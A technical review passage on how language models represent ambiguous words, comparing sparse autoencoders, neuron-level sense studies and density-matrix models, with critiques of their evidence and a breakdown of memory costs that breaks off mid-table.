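A language model changes a word's vector from layer to layer by combining it with information from the context. These vectors are called activations, and each number in them is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is feature superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

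A space with d dimensions can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions. But as Svozil (2025) explains in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, the number of nearly perpendicular directions, within a fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with d. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions.

The disadvantage is cross-talk. Suppose an activation is h = au + bv, where u and v are feature directions of length 1. Reading off the first feature with a dot product gives

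u · h = a + b(u · v)

The second term is an error caused by the other feature. If k random features of similar strength are active together, the errors add up to about √(k/d) times the strength of one feature. With 768 dimensions, that is 0.11 for ten active features and 0.36 for a hundred. A network can therefore store many features as long as few are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these features. It rewrites an activation x as

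x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and d₁, d₂ and so on are feature directions from a large learned dictionary. The numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, which are never negative, measure how active each feature is. A standard SAE computes each one with a linear function followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy and the second pushes most of the activities to 0, with λ setting the balance.

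This is the same idea as discourse atoms, applied to each occurrence of a word instead of to the word as a whole. In an ideal dictionary, *bank* would activate a finance feature in a sentence about loans and a river feature in a sentence about fishing.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this with PS-Eval, a benchmark of 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. Their paper, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, uses "polysemous" for all ambiguous words. In half of the pairs, the shared word has the same meaning, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, it has different meanings, as when one "space" is a gap and the other is where an astronaut walks. For each sentence, they found the SAE feature that responded most strongly to the word. This feature should be the same for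 both sentences if the word's meaning is the same, and different otherwise.

They report several scores. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same strongest feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that really have the same meaning. F1 combines recall and precision. Two useless SAEs show how to read these scores:

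| SAE | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same feature | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Picks features at random | about 0% | about 100% | about 50% | about 0% |

Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activity reaches the highest possible specificity, and they recommend accuracy or F1 as safer single measures. But an SAE that never separates senses still gets a fairly high F1 score.

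Most of Minegishi and colleagues' findings concern GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Standard ReLU sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and TopK, two newer types designed to reconstruct better with fewer active features. So better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better separation of senses, although F1 alone isn't enough to determine which type separates them best. Specificity rose from about the sixth layer onwards, which Minegishi and colleagues take as evidence that deeper layers distinguish senses better. But reconstruction error rose in the same layers, and a less reliable SAE could also pick different features more often.

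SAEs trained on the output of the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, had the highest specificity but the lowest F1. Their specificity may have been high because they were sensitive to meaning or because they gave different features to almost any two sentences.

The result for dictionary size is clearer because it is measured by accuracy, which rose as the dictionary grew from 8 to 64 times the number of dimensions and then levelled off.

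Some individual features matched senses well. In the sentence about astronauts, the strongest feature for *space* promoted the words *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*. In the sentence about teeth, it promoted *Layout*, *occupied* and *vacated*. The feature for *ball* in the sense of a dance matched less well. Its top three outputs were *oons*, *istics* and *oon*, which complete *balloons*, *ballistics* and *balloon*, so it seems to respond to the letters *ball* rather than to dancing.

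### A word form or two compressed concepts?

A neuron that responds to both senses of *bank* could be combining two unrelated concepts, or it could simply respond to the word *bank*. Testing it on other words would distinguish these explanations:

| The neuron represents | *bank* (money) | *bank* (river) | *lender* | *shore* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word form *bank* | active | active | inactive | inactive |
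| the concept of finance | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| finance and rivers, compressed | active | active | active | active |

Only the last row describes feature superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from the word form. The study took 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from SemCor, a corpus hand-labelled with WordNet senses, and compared activations for pairs of sentences. Each pair had either the same word or different words, with either the same meaning or different meanings, which gave four conditions. Synonyms for the condition with different words and the same meaning were available for 251 of the 407 words.

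The nine models tested had 110 million to 70 billion parameters and included GPT-2, BERT and LLaMA-2. In all nine, activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa take the similarity for the same word with different meanings, subtract the similarity for different words with the same meaning, and divide the result by the difference between the two extreme conditions (same word and meaning, and different word and meaning). A positive ratio means that sharing a word increases similarity more than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the influence of the word form weakens as the model processes the context but doesn't disappear.

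SAEs inherit this overlap. Ait Hou and Hwa call a feature sense-blind if it is active for both senses of a word and its average activity differs by less than half a standard deviation between them. Among the features active for ambiguous words, 18% to 32% were sense-blind in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. A larger dictionary didn't help:

| GPT-2 layer | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
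|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

These dictionaries are about 43 and 171 times as large as GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the result fits the plateau in PS-Eval.

But not every sense-blind feature represents a word form. The paper's main example is a feature that is sense-blind for 232 of the words, including *foot*, *church*, *kick* and *dance*, and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature this common can't identify a particular word and probably represents something much more general. There is nothing wrong with a general feature responding to both senses of *bank*. If the counts are comparable, this one feature makes up about a fifth of the sense-blind features in its layer. The 18% to 36% is therefore better read as the share of features that don't help separate senses than as the share that confuse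 them.

Correcting for word forms has also had a modest effect on measures of superposition so far. When Ait Hou and Hwa made this correction, 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons labeled polysemantic by standard scores lost that label. They consider this a conservative estimate.

### Can a simple classifier tell the senses apart?

The same paper shows that some neurons do distinguish senses. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its average activation differs by more than two standard deviations between two senses of a word. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons pass this test for a given word. Linear classifiers then tried to identify the sense from different groups of neurons:

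| Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% |
| Random | 68.9% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% |

The contrast may be exaggerated. The words had as few as five sentences per sense. With five, about 1.3% of normally distributed neurons unrelated to meaning would pass the test by chance, compared with about 0.03% with ten. If the researchers tested the classifiers on the same sentences they had used to choose the neurons, the 91.1% figure is too high.

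The result for the sense-blind neurons supports the same conclusion, since guessing between two equally common senses should give 50% accuracy. If the two senses have equal averages over all the sentences, leaving one sentence out for testing shifts the average of its own sense away from it, so the classifier tends to choose the wrong sense.

A second test used 20 ambiguous words with more broadly defined senses. Linear classifiers chose the right sense 88.3% of the time using all the neurons in a GPT-2 layer, 89.8% using the most selective quarter, and 83.6% using sense-blind neurons. The senses are therefore largely separable with a simple classifier, even in a small model from 2019, and selecting neurons helps only a little. The high score for the sense-blind neurons suggests that information about senses is spread widely across the network.

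Ait Hou and Hwa also removed selected neurons, by replacing their activations with their average value, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on the others. For the neurons of the other sense, the corresponding changes were 0.55 and −0.10. Only the 2.62 increase was clearly larger than the changes from removing random neurons, which were as large as 0.64.

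These classifiers can separate the senses in a language model quite well, but they need labelled examples. Finding the senses without labels is much harder. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which no unsupervised clustering method did better than putting every occurrence of a word into one group.

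### How the separation changes between layers

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three models. They used up to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms and up to 94 with words such as *mouse* (animal, computer device), whose newer sense grew out of the older one. For each layer, they measured the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, between the two vectors of the word. These are the results for homonyms, as averages for GPT-2 and medians for the others:

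| Model | Parameters | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The distance peaked in the middle layers and then shrank, while the model's next-word predictions kept moving apart. In GPT-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, rose from 2.08 in early layers to 10.70 in middle layers and 16.45 in late ones. The pattern was the same for words with related senses.

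The senses may still be separable when the cosine distance between their vectors shrinks, because the late layers may only be adding a large component that both vectors share, like the 4 in the earlier example of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Training classifiers on each layer would show whether a straight line still separates the senses, but Scott and colleagues didn't do this.

The choice of layer would affect density matrices built from a language model. For two equally common senses with the median distances in Qwen, the entropy would fall from 0.62 in the middle layers to 0.51 in the late ones, so the word would look less ambiguous in the layers where the model's predictions differ most.

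Scott and colleagues also copied a word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. When they did this in a late layer, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence the vector came from. They conclude that the late vectors determine the output. This is partly true by construction, because a model computes its prediction at each position from the last layer's vector there. The results from the middle layers are more informative. The match there was between 66% and 79% for homonyms, so the vector already contained much of the relevant context.

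It is less certain that the distances measure senses, because two sentences on different topics would give different vectors even for an unambiguous word. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances in Llama were much smaller, between 0.11 and 0.22. But reordering keeps the topic the same, so a better control would be to compare the same word with the same sense in two unrelated sentences, like one of Ait Hou and Hwa's conditions.

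Another problem is that the clue to a word's sense may come after the word. All three models read from left to right, so a word's vector can't depend on anything after it. In the test sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has read only "The" before *bank*, so its vectors for *bank* can't show that the river sense is meant.

### Regions instead of directions

SAEs assume that each concept has one direction that applies everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of activations into regions instead. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a few local directions, which are the columns of a matrix Wₖ, and an activation in that region is

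x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where z contains its coordinates along the local directions. The whole model is a mixture of Gaussians, like the multi-sense embeddings of Athiwaratkun and Wilson, but it covers the occurrences of all words together.

Some regions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B cover a broad theme, such as film genres. Others are narrow and contain mostly one word form. In a narrow region for *National*, one local direction promotes *Register* and *Historic*, another *League* and *Football*, and a third *Commission* and *Congress*. These are different uses of *National*, but its basic meaning is the same in all three.

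Shafran and colleagues didn't test word senses, but their model could represent them in two ways. The two senses of *bank* could fall into separate regions for finance and rivers, each with its own centre, or they could share a region for the word *bank* and differ only along its local directions. The regions tended to follow word forms in Gemma and themes in Llama, so how senses are represented may depend on the language model.

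Senses that share a region are hard to separate for the same reason as in a density matrix. The local directions enter the model only through WₖWₖᵀ, so the data don't determine the individual directions. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the space that the directions span as a whole.

The comparison with SAEs measured how much of each reconstruction came from parts that made sense in context. The average was 96% for regions and 29% for SAEs, based on 50 activations per method. For SAEs, a judge compared existing feature descriptions with the context, while for local coordinates, people looked at neighbouring examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from poor descriptions of SAE features.

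### Do contextual embeddings make mixtures unnecessary?

If a language model already gives *bank* different vectors in *river bank* and *central bank*, a mixture of senses may only be useful for words out of context, such as dictionary entries. This is a serious objection to density matrices because language models are mostly used on words in sentences, and the best models identify the right sense in the great majority of cases. Density-matrix models are also meant to produce a nearly pure state once the context is clear, and a contextual embedding achieves the same result without storing a matrix for every word.

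However, some contexts leave the sense open. "We met at the bank" could refer to either kind of bank, and an earlier sentence may not help. For a model that reads left to right, the sense is also undecided when the clue comes after the word, as in the sentence about the muddy bank.

A single vector may represent an ambiguous word badly. A vector halfway between the two senses of *bank* would resemble *flood insurance*, just as the sum of the two senses does.

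In principle, though, a language model can represent uncertainty about a word's sense without putting the word halfway between its senses. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers, while a symmetric 17 × 17 matrix has 153 independent ones, so the vectors have enough room to store the probability of each sense in some other form. The model's output is also a probability distribution over next words, which can give some weight to financial continuations and some to riverside ones. A density matrix, however, comes with a fixed rule for reading the uncertainty.

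There is little evidence on how language models handle words whose sense the context leaves open. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested *Apple*, which can mean a fruit or a company, by using the activations of class names to classify descriptions such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity". In Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 69% when the single name *Apple* stood for both meanings and 65.7% when the fruit and the company had separate names. They conclude that both meanings coexist in the activation for *Apple*.

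The two scores don't support that conclusion very well. With four fruits and four companies, using one name for both meanings reduces the number of classes from eight to seven, which makes the task easier. The results suggest that the vector for *Apple* resembles descriptions of both meanings, as an average of the two would, but they don't show whether the model represents the meanings as alternatives.

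The other experiments don't settle this either. PS-Eval and the study by Ait Hou and Hwa used sentences with labelled senses, and Scott and colleagues wrote sentences meant to make one sense clear. A better test would use sentences that people find ambiguous, ask people how likely each sense is, and check whether those probabilities can be read from the model's activations. The same sentences could be used to test density matrices, which have also mostly been tested on phrases with one intended sense.

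### Comparing density matrices with sparse autoencoders

No published experiment appears to compare density matrices with SAEs directly. They describe different things, since a density matrix usually represents a word across all its occurrences, while an SAE describes one occurrence at a time. But simple algebra connects them. Suppose an SAE reconstructs each occurrence of *bank* as x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, ignoring the constant and the error. The average outer product over all occurrences, which is what BERT2DM uses as a density matrix apart from its scale, is then

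Σᵢ Σⱼ mean(fᵢfⱼ) dᵢdⱼᵀ

If *bank* activates only a finance feature and a river feature, and never both at once, the cross terms between them are zero, which leaves mean(f₁²)d₁d₁ᵀ + mean(f₂²)d₂d₂ᵀ, a mixture of two senses. In this ideal case, the SAE supplies the sense directions, which the density matrix alone doesn't determine. A feature for the word form *bank* would add cross terms, because it is active together with each of the other two.

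A direct comparison could therefore apply both methods to the same occurrences of a word, with senses labelled by hand. It could test whether the SAE features or the eigenvectors of the matrix lie closer to the average vector of each sense, and whether either method's weights match how often the senses occur.

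## What do neural models that use density matrices let us inspect?

Some neural networks compute density matrices as an intermediate step, and their designers often argue that this makes the networks easier to interpret. Most of these matrices mix the words in a stretch of text, the pieces of a definition, or a language model's candidates for the next word, rather than the senses of a word.

People can also easily overrate a part because it looks readable. Better evidence would be that they can use the part to predict what the network does, that changing it changes the output as expected, or that it gives correct predictions about new data.

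### A window of text as a mixture of words

Li, Wang and Melucci (2019), in *CNM*, describe a "complex-valued network for matching" that ranks candidate answers to a question. It works in five steps:

1. Each word has a vector of 50 complex numbers. Each number has an amplitude r and a phase φ, and is written re^(iφ). The amplitudes start from GloVe vectors and the phases start at random.
2. The network scales each vector to length 1, which gives a pure state w, and uses the original length as the word's weight.
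3. For each window of one to four neighbouring words, it converts the weights into probabilities and forms the mixture ρ = p₁w₁w₁† + p₂w₂w₂† + …, where † means transposing a vector and reversing the sign of its imaginary parts.
4. It computes the score of each window along a set of trained measurement vectors, using the probability rule tr(ρP).
5. For each measurement vector it keeps the highest score in the sentence. The cosine between the question's list of scores and the answer's list says how well they match.

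The phases control interference between the parts of a word. If *bank* is (√0.7, √0.3 e^(iφ)), its score along *flood insurance*, (1, 1)/√2, is 0.5 + 0.458 cos φ. This is 0.958 at a phase of 0, the same as for the sum of senses, and 0.5 at 90 degrees, the same as for the mixture. But even at 90 degrees the word is a pure state with entropy 0, and a different test direction would reveal the interference. Li, Wang and Melucci suggest that phases may reflect sentiment or ambiguity, but leave it to future work to connect them to anything specific.

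A word's own ambiguity is therefore represented in the sum, and the mixture only combines different words. This reverses the usual meaning of entropy. *Bank* on its own has entropy 0, although it has two senses. If *river* is (0, 1) and the two words have equal weights, the window *river bank* has an entropy of 0.53. Adding *river* settles the sense of *bank* but makes the state more mixed, whereas Piedeleu and colleagues wanted context to make it purer.

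The mixture also doesn't depend on word order within a window. Reversing a whole sentence leaves the same words together in every window, and the last step discards each score's position in the sentence. So "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same representation, apart from any edge effects.

The network did about as well as ordinary networks of its time on two sets of questions. The table gives mean average precision (MAP), which depends on the ranks of all the correct answers, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer.

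| Model | TREC QA, MAP | TREC QA, MRR | WikiQA, MAP | WikiQA, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNM | 0.770 | 0.859 | 0.675 | 0.686 |
| NNQLM-II, an earlier density-matrix network | 0.759 | 0.825 | 0.650 | 0.659 |
| MP-CNN, a convolutional network | 0.777 | 0.836 | – | – |
| AP-BiLSTM, a recurrent network | – | – | 0.671 | 0.684 |

The TREC QA test set has only 68 questions, so moving the correct answer from second to first place on about three of them would be enough to produce CNM's 0.023 lead over MP-CNN in MRR. The comparison includes no contextual model such as BERT.

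On TREC QA, the network's MAP fell from 0.770 to 0.711 when real numbers replaced complex ones, even though the real vectors were twice as long. It fell to 0.697 with one density matrix for the whole sentence instead of one per window, and to 0.695 when tr(ρσ) replaced the trained measurements. None of these tests compared the mixture in each window with a sum of the same word vectors, so they don't show whether mixing helps.

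Li, Wang and Melucci inspected two parts of the network. The first was the word weights. Words with large weights include *president*, *philosophy* and *women*, and words with small weights include *may*, *be* and 71.2. This mostly makes sense, but *born* also has one of the smallest weights, even though one of the paper's example questions is "When was Florence Nightingale born?" Networks without density matrices can also learn word weights.

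The paper also interprets the measurement vectors by looking at the words nearest to each one. One vector is close to *andrews*, *paul* and *manson*, which are clearly names. Another is close to *cools*, *injection*, *boiling* and *adrift*, which the paper describes as movement verbs, and a third is close to *historically*, *19th-century*, *genetic* and *hatchback*, which it describes as history. The paper says that there is no clear explanation of the measurements. It reports no test with people and no intervention.

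CNM's final score is a cosine, so one can calculate exactly how much each measurement vector contributes to the match between a question and an answer. This also makes it easy to test what a vector represents. For example, one could delete the vector that seems to represent names and check whether performance drops most on questions about people. Many networks don't allow such an exact breakdown, so this may be the best reason to call CNM interpretable.

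### Sum against mixture in a taxonomy

*QuanTaxo* (Mishra, Patni et al., 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison of sums and mixtures. The task is to add new terms to a taxonomy, a hierarchy of concepts in which, for example, *groundwater* belongs under *water*. BERT encodes the name and definition of each term, and the model turns BERT's output into a density matrix in one of two ways. The superposition version makes a pure state from a single vector for the whole text, while the mixture version mixes the vectors of the individual tokens (words or word pieces).

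Both versions multiply the matrices of the new term and a possible parent. They pass the trace and the diagonal of the product to a small network, which scores the pair. The table shows how often each version chose the right parent, in per cent:

| Taxonomy | Best earlier method | Mixture | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 45.5 | 46.6 | 49.2 |
| Science | 44.5 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Computer science | 31.8 | 33.2 | 35.7 |
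| WordNet | 25.3 | 22.1 | 25.8 |
| Psychology | 25.9 | 23.5 | 27.3 |

The superposition version also did better on two other measures, and so did better in all 15 comparisons. Some of the leads are small. On the environment taxonomy, for example, the lead was 2.6 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.1 points for each version.

The comparison isn't fair, however, because the two versions start from different vectors. The superposition version uses the vector of a special token at the start of the text, in which BERT has already combined information from all the words, rather than a sum of the vectors that the other version mixes. A fair test would add up the token vectors in one version and mix the same vectors in the other. Even that test would compare ways of combining the words in a definition, not ways of combining the senses of a word.

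The superposition version doesn't need density matrices, because it could compute all its features directly from the vectors of the term and the parent. If these vectors are q and p, the product of their matrices is (q†p)qp†. Each diagonal entry is an entry of q times the complex conjugate of the matching entry of p, multiplied by the same number, q†p. The model's success is therefore weak evidence that density matrices are useful for representing uncertainty.

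The evidence on interpretability is limited. Mishra and colleagues show the diagonal for one term, *environmental impact*, with its true parent and with one wrong parent. The values are higher and more even for the true parent. They also suggest that low scores can indicate mistakes, and list eight examples in which the four correct choices score 0.999 or more and the four wrong ones score less. But one of the wrong choices, *genetics* as the parent of *enzymology*, still scores 0.978. Testing the idea would require setting a threshold and counting how many errors on new terms score below it.

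### Adding up dictionary definitions

In *Quantum Visual Word Sense Disambiguation* (Qiao, Zhang and Hu, 2025), the vectors represent senses, at least roughly. The task is to choose which of ten images fits a short phrase containing an ambiguous word, such as "Andromeda tree". The model collects several definitions of the word, then encodes the definitions, the phrase and the images with CLIP, a network that places texts and images in the same space.

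Each definition gᵢ gets a probability aᵢ² proportional to its squared cosine with the phrase. An earlier method, CIM, measures how well an image fits each definition and averages the results, weighted by probability, as a mixture does. The new method first adds the weighted definitions into one vector, G = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, and then scores an image v by (v · G)². Expanding the square gives the mixture's score plus an interference term for each pair of definitions.

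A small example shows the effect of the interference. Suppose two definitions are equally likely. Image A has a cosine of 0.9 with the first and 0 with the second, while image B has a cosine of 0.6 with both. The mixture scores A at 0.405 and B at 0.36, so A ranks first. The sum also scores A at 0.405 but scores B at 0.72, so B ranks first. Ranking B first is an improvement if the definitions describe the same sense in different words, because the right image should fit both. If they describe unrelated senses, the sum favors an image that is a bit like each, which is the same problem as with *flood insurance*.

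The table gives the percentage of phrases for which each method chose the right image. The expert definitions come mainly from WordNet, and GPT-4 wrote the others.

| CLIP version | Definitions | Mixture (CIM) | Sum, simulated quantum circuit | Sum, ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | expert | 83.39 | 84.28 | 84.06 |
| Small | GPT-4 | 77.43 | 84.61 | 84.99 |
| Large | expert | 88.62 | – | 88.99 |
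| Large | GPT-4 | 86.24 | – | 89.63 |

The sum is ahead in every row, by less than a point with expert definitions and by 3 to 8 points with GPT-4's. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to biases in the individual definitions, which the sum evens out. In support, they found little difference between the methods for words with at most one WordNet sense, where there should be no interference. For words with ten or more senses, the same expert definitions gave 61% with the mixture and 84% with the sum. (That breakdown has a bookkeeping error, since its rows contain 3,934 phrases and the stated total is 2,000.)

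The gain can be explained without the quantum language. G is the same for all ten images, so ranking them by (v · G)² gives the same order as ranking them by their squared cosine with a weighted average of the definitions.

The phases add almost nothing to accuracy. The ordinary program sets the phase term for each pair of definitions to the cosine between them, rather than learning complex vectors. Setting the term to 1 lowered accuracy from 84.06% to 83.97%, a difference of about 12 of the 12,896 phrases. The accuracies of the circuit and the ordinary program, which the paper calls theoretically equivalent, differ by more than that.

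People could inspect the probability of each definition and the interference between each pair of definitions. Checking whether the most probable definition is the correct sense would test interpretability directly, but the paper only checks whether the model picks the right image.

Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*, apply sums to whole prompts. Their method can generate text from a prompt about a forest and a prompt about snow, for example, and lets us read the weight of each prompt at every step. They showed that the text keeps traces of the prompt that is not dominant at the end, but they did not show that the weights predict what the text will contain.

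### Mixtures of possible next words

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* uses a density matrix that mixes the embeddings of a language model's candidates for the next word. The matrix distinguishes uncertainty between similar words from uncertainty between unrelated ones, even when the probabilities are the same. Suppose a model has to continue "The orphan watched other families through the window with quiet" and gives *longing* and *yearning* a probability of 0.5 each. In SmolLM-360M, a small language model, the embeddings of these words have a cosine of 0.85, so the purity of the mixture, tr(ρ²), is (1 + 0.85²)/2 = 0.86. If the candidates were *longing* and *table*, with perpendicular embeddings, the purity would be 0.5. Dividing 1 by the purity gives the effective number of different candidates, which is 1.16 in the first case and 2 in the second.

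*QLENS* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) instead represents a model's output as a pure state in which every possible output has its own axis, perpendicular to all the others, so *yearning* is as different from *longing* as *table* is.

*Phantom Transitions* uses its matrices to study fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on ten hand-picked sentences whose correct next word has a close competitor. It scores each word by tr(ρP), so a word's score also includes part of the probability of similar words. If the probability of *longing* rises by 0.1 and nothing else changes, its score rises by 0.1 and the score of *yearning* rises by 0.072, so its lead over *yearning* grows by only 0.028.

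This lead sometimes jumped in a single training step. The paper traces the jumps to the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities and can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the probabilities. The jumps don't require the embeddings to move, because they still occurred in Pythia-70M and LLaMA-3.2-1B when the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the embeddings fixed. In two other models, the jumps disappeared under LoRA.

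This is a proper intervention, and it ruled out an attractive explanation of where the jumps come from. It did not test whether the density matrix shows anything useful that the probabilities don't.

The reported jump in the lead for *longing* in SmolLM-360M, from −0.1 to 0.95, is also inconsistent with the paper's own definition. Under that definition, the lead would be 1 − 0.85² = 0.28 if *longing* had all the probability, and no mixture of candidates could raise it above √(1 − 0.85²) = 0.53. The ordinary difference between the two words' probabilities could reach 0.95, so the researchers may have plotted that by mistake.

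In another test, they set the competitor's probability to 0 and rescaled the rest. This raised the correct word's probability by about 5% at most, and they concluded that many similar words were keeping it low. But rescaling just divides the correct word's probability by 1 minus the competitor's, so the result shows only that the competitor had no more than about 5% of the probability.

The paper also predicted the threshold at which LoRA training starts to put the correct word first in GPT-Neo-125M, a model it had not used for fitting. The prediction was off by 2.1%. To make it, the paper averaged a ratio measured in three other models (0.90, 1.37 and 2.83). Using any one of these values instead of the average would have given an error of 22% to 85%, so the close match is partly luck. The calculation uses only that ratio, the learning rate and the cosine between the competing words, so its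 success isn't evidence that the purity or the eigenvalues are informative.

### Entropy as a warning of wrong answers

The best-tested use of these matrices is to estimate how likely a language model is to be wrong. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question and fill a matrix with the similarity between each pair. They scale the matrix to trace 1 and compute its von Neumann entropy.

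This matrix has one row per answer, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and so the same entropy, as a mixture of the answers' vectors. If the columns of B are those vectors, each multiplied by the square root of its answer's probability, the mixture is BBᵀ and the similarity matrix is BᵀB. Two equally likely answers with a similarity of 0.9 give the rows (0.5, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.5), the eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.05, and an entropy of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for two equally likely answers that are unrelated.

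An earlier method, semantic entropy, groups answers that imply each other but ignores similarity between groups, so it treats *apple* and *Granny Smith* as no closer than *apple* and *house*. Nikitin and colleagues proved that semantic entropy is a special case of their method. Across 60 combinations of tasks and language models of up to 70 billion parameters, they report better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods.

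Testing whether the entropy predicts something outside the matrix gives stronger evidence than a list of nearest words. But the entropy is a single number that doesn't explain the error, and it is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to individual words. If a model splits its probability between "699" and "499" after "$1,", the split reflects uncertainty about the price, while a split between "an" and "the" reflects only a choice of phrasing. The method combines a matrix N, which shows which candidates are compatible, with a diagonal matrix A of the candidates' probabilities. The result is √A N √A, the same formula as Phaser. Its entropy is high only if the probability is spread over candidates that contradict each other.

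To detect contradictions, Dentan and colleagues take each candidate's most frequent neighbours on Wikipedia and count how many two candidates share. Candidates with the same neighbours can replace each other in a text, so the method treats them as rivals. *Phantom Transitions* makes nearly the opposite assumption. Words with similar neighbours tend to have similar embeddings, so a mixture of "699" and "499" could look almost pure even though the model is guessing between them. Counting neighbours could instead mistake synonyms for contradictions. Dentan and colleagues tested 100 pairs of synonyms and report that their method rated them as clearly more compatible than words that are merely related.

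They tested the method on two sets of factual errors by 16 language models in four languages. For the claims it ranked most suspicious, up to the point where it had found 20% of the errors, its average precision was 78%, compared with 69% for CCP, an established method, though CCP was slightly better overall.

None of these methods measures the ambiguity of a word. A procedure in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) comes closer because it collects answers to several clarified versions of a question. It compares the entropy of the pooled answers with the average entropy within each version. Suppose the question is "How do I get to the bank?" and the model gives one fixed answer for the financial kind and an unrelated one for the river kind. The entropy is 0.69 for the pooled answers and 0 within each version, so all of the entropy comes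 from the two readings.

According to the paper, this measures how much the answers vary under the chosen clarifications, not how ambiguous the question is. If the answer to "Is the bank far from here?" were "no" for both kinds of bank, the difference would be 0, but *bank* would be just as ambiguous.

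## What do density matrices cost in memory and computation?

Networks such as CNM can discard a density matrix once they have processed the text it represents. A model of word meaning has to keep one for every word in its vocabulary, so the size of the matrices matters more. If the model stores every entry, memory grows with the square of the number of dimensions. If it stores the sense vectors instead, it needs no more memory than an ordinary model with several vectors per word.

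### Counting the numbers

In an n-dimensional space, a noun vector has n entries. A real density matrix has n² entries, but only n(n + 1)/2 are distinct because the matrix is symmetric. Adjectives and verbs have much larger arrays in DisCoCat, and density matrices square the size of those arrays by doubling every index.

The table shows how many numbers are needed to represent one word, assuming that the sentence space also has n dimensions. The last column uses the activation width of Llama-3.1-8B. For adjectives and verbs, the table counts all entries, but using symmetry would roughly halve the density-matrix figures.

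| Word and model | Formula | n = 17 | n = 300 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, vector | n | 17 | 300 | 4,096 |
| Noun, density matrix | n(n + 1)/2 | 153 | 45,150 | 8.4 million |
| Adjective, vector model | n² | 289 | 90,000 | 16.8 million |
| Adjective, density-matrix model | n⁴ | 83,521 | 8.1 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Transitive verb, vector model | n³ | 4,913 | 27 million | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
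| Transitive verb, density-matrix model | n⁶ | 24 million | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10²¹ |

At four bytes per number, a single transitive verb with n = 300 would take up about 2.9 million gigabytes. Reducing the sentence space to two axes, true and false, would still leave the verb with 32 billion entries.

Storing a verb in this form is unnecessary. Piedeleu and colleagues sum the outer products of a verb's subjects and objects, which takes only n² numbers per sense. The grammar requires a third index for the sentence, but a later step supplies it by copying one of the other two, so the larger array contains no new information. At n = 300, a verb with five senses needs 450,000 numbers with this method, or 45,150 with a noun-sized matrix, as in the models of Meyer and Lewis.

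### Storing the senses instead of the matrix

Even with verbs the same size as nouns, a large vocabulary is expensive. These are the totals for 50,000 words at n = 4,096:

| What the model stores | Numbers | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per word | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 0.8 GB |
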